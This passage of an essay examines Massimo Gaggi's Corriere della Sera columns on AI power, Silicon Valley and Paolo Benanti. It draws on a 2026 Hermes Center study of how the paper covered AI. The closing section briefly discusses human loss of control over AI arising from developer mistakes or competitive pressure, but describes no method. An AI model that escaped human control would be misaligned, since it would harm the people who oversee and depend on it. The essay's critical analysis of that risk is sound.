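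Gaggi could have drawn on his earlier columns to object to Benanti's description of power as disembodied. Those columns nearly always show particular people exercising power, as when Altman launches a product, Zuckerberg abolishes fact-checking or Thiel defends monopolies. The review itself mentions the "four or five" dominant players in AI. If a few identifiable companies hold the power, governments can use familiar tools such as antitrust cases and liability, and calling it disembodied makes the owners harder to see. Benanti's account works better for effects that nobody in particular intends, such as recommendation algorithms gradually changing what people believe. Neither the quotations nor Gaggi's comments explain how a law would put ethics into an algorithm.

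### AI in the rest of *Corriere*

Gaggi's scepticism about technology companies was not typical of the newspaper, at least in 2024. Carrer and Chiusi (2026) examined 200 items on AI in *Corriere*'s print edition between 1 May and 3 July 2024 in *La rappresentazione mediatica dell'IA in Italia*, their study of four Italian dailies for the Hermes Center, a digital rights organisation. Of these items, 38 percent appeared in the economics pages, 24.5 percent in current affairs and 21.5 percent in culture and entertainment. American companies dominated the coverage, with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia well ahead of the rest.

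The paper mostly presented AI's benefits as real and its risks as hypothetical, and it often relied on the people selling the products to describe the benefits. Carrer and Chiusi found no voices of people harmed by AI or of groups that defend them. None of the 200 items dealt specifically with AI in border control, policing or political repression. The sample covers only two months and leaves out the paper's supplements and website, so these gaps may be smaller in the paper's coverage as a whole.

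These findings cover a newspaper with many writers, so Gaggi's opinions can't be inferred from them. His column on Johansson and OpenAI appeared in the same two months and was about what the company had already done. In it he treated Altman's remark that AI will happen "whether you like it or not" as a sign of Silicon Valley's dominant culture. The study quotes *Corriere*'s publisher, Urbano Cairo, expressing a similar idea, that technology and progress cannot be stopped.

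### Extinction and loss of control

Carrer and Chiusi name Gaggi once, in a footnote about an editorial from those two months. By their summary, he argued that existential risks belonged to the past and that people should now worry about less apocalyptic but more real dangers, such as the creation of new viruses and disinformation. They considered this an exception to the paper's usual treatment of risk. They summarize his argument in one sentence without quoting it, so his reasons are unknown. New viruses are a strange example, because an engineered pandemic is one way AI might help cause a catastrophe on the scale he was dismissing.

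Gaggi's columns on OpenAI, Trump and Benanti do not mention human extinction. He comes closest to discussing the loss of human control in his January 2025 column on Trump and the technology leaders. He wrote there that, since nobody wants humanity enslaved by machines, human beings, with their prejudices and their capacity to build and destroy, will clearly always hold the immense power to direct how technology is used.

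The second half of that sentence does not follow from the first. People who worry about losing control of AI generally think it could happen even if nobody wants it, because developers make mistakes or because competition pushes them to hand over decisions faster than they can check the results. Gaggi had described that kind of competition in his first column on OpenAI. His premise is also doubtful, given what he wrote in June 2026 about Yarvin, who would welcome a post-human future and a ruler guided by an AI.
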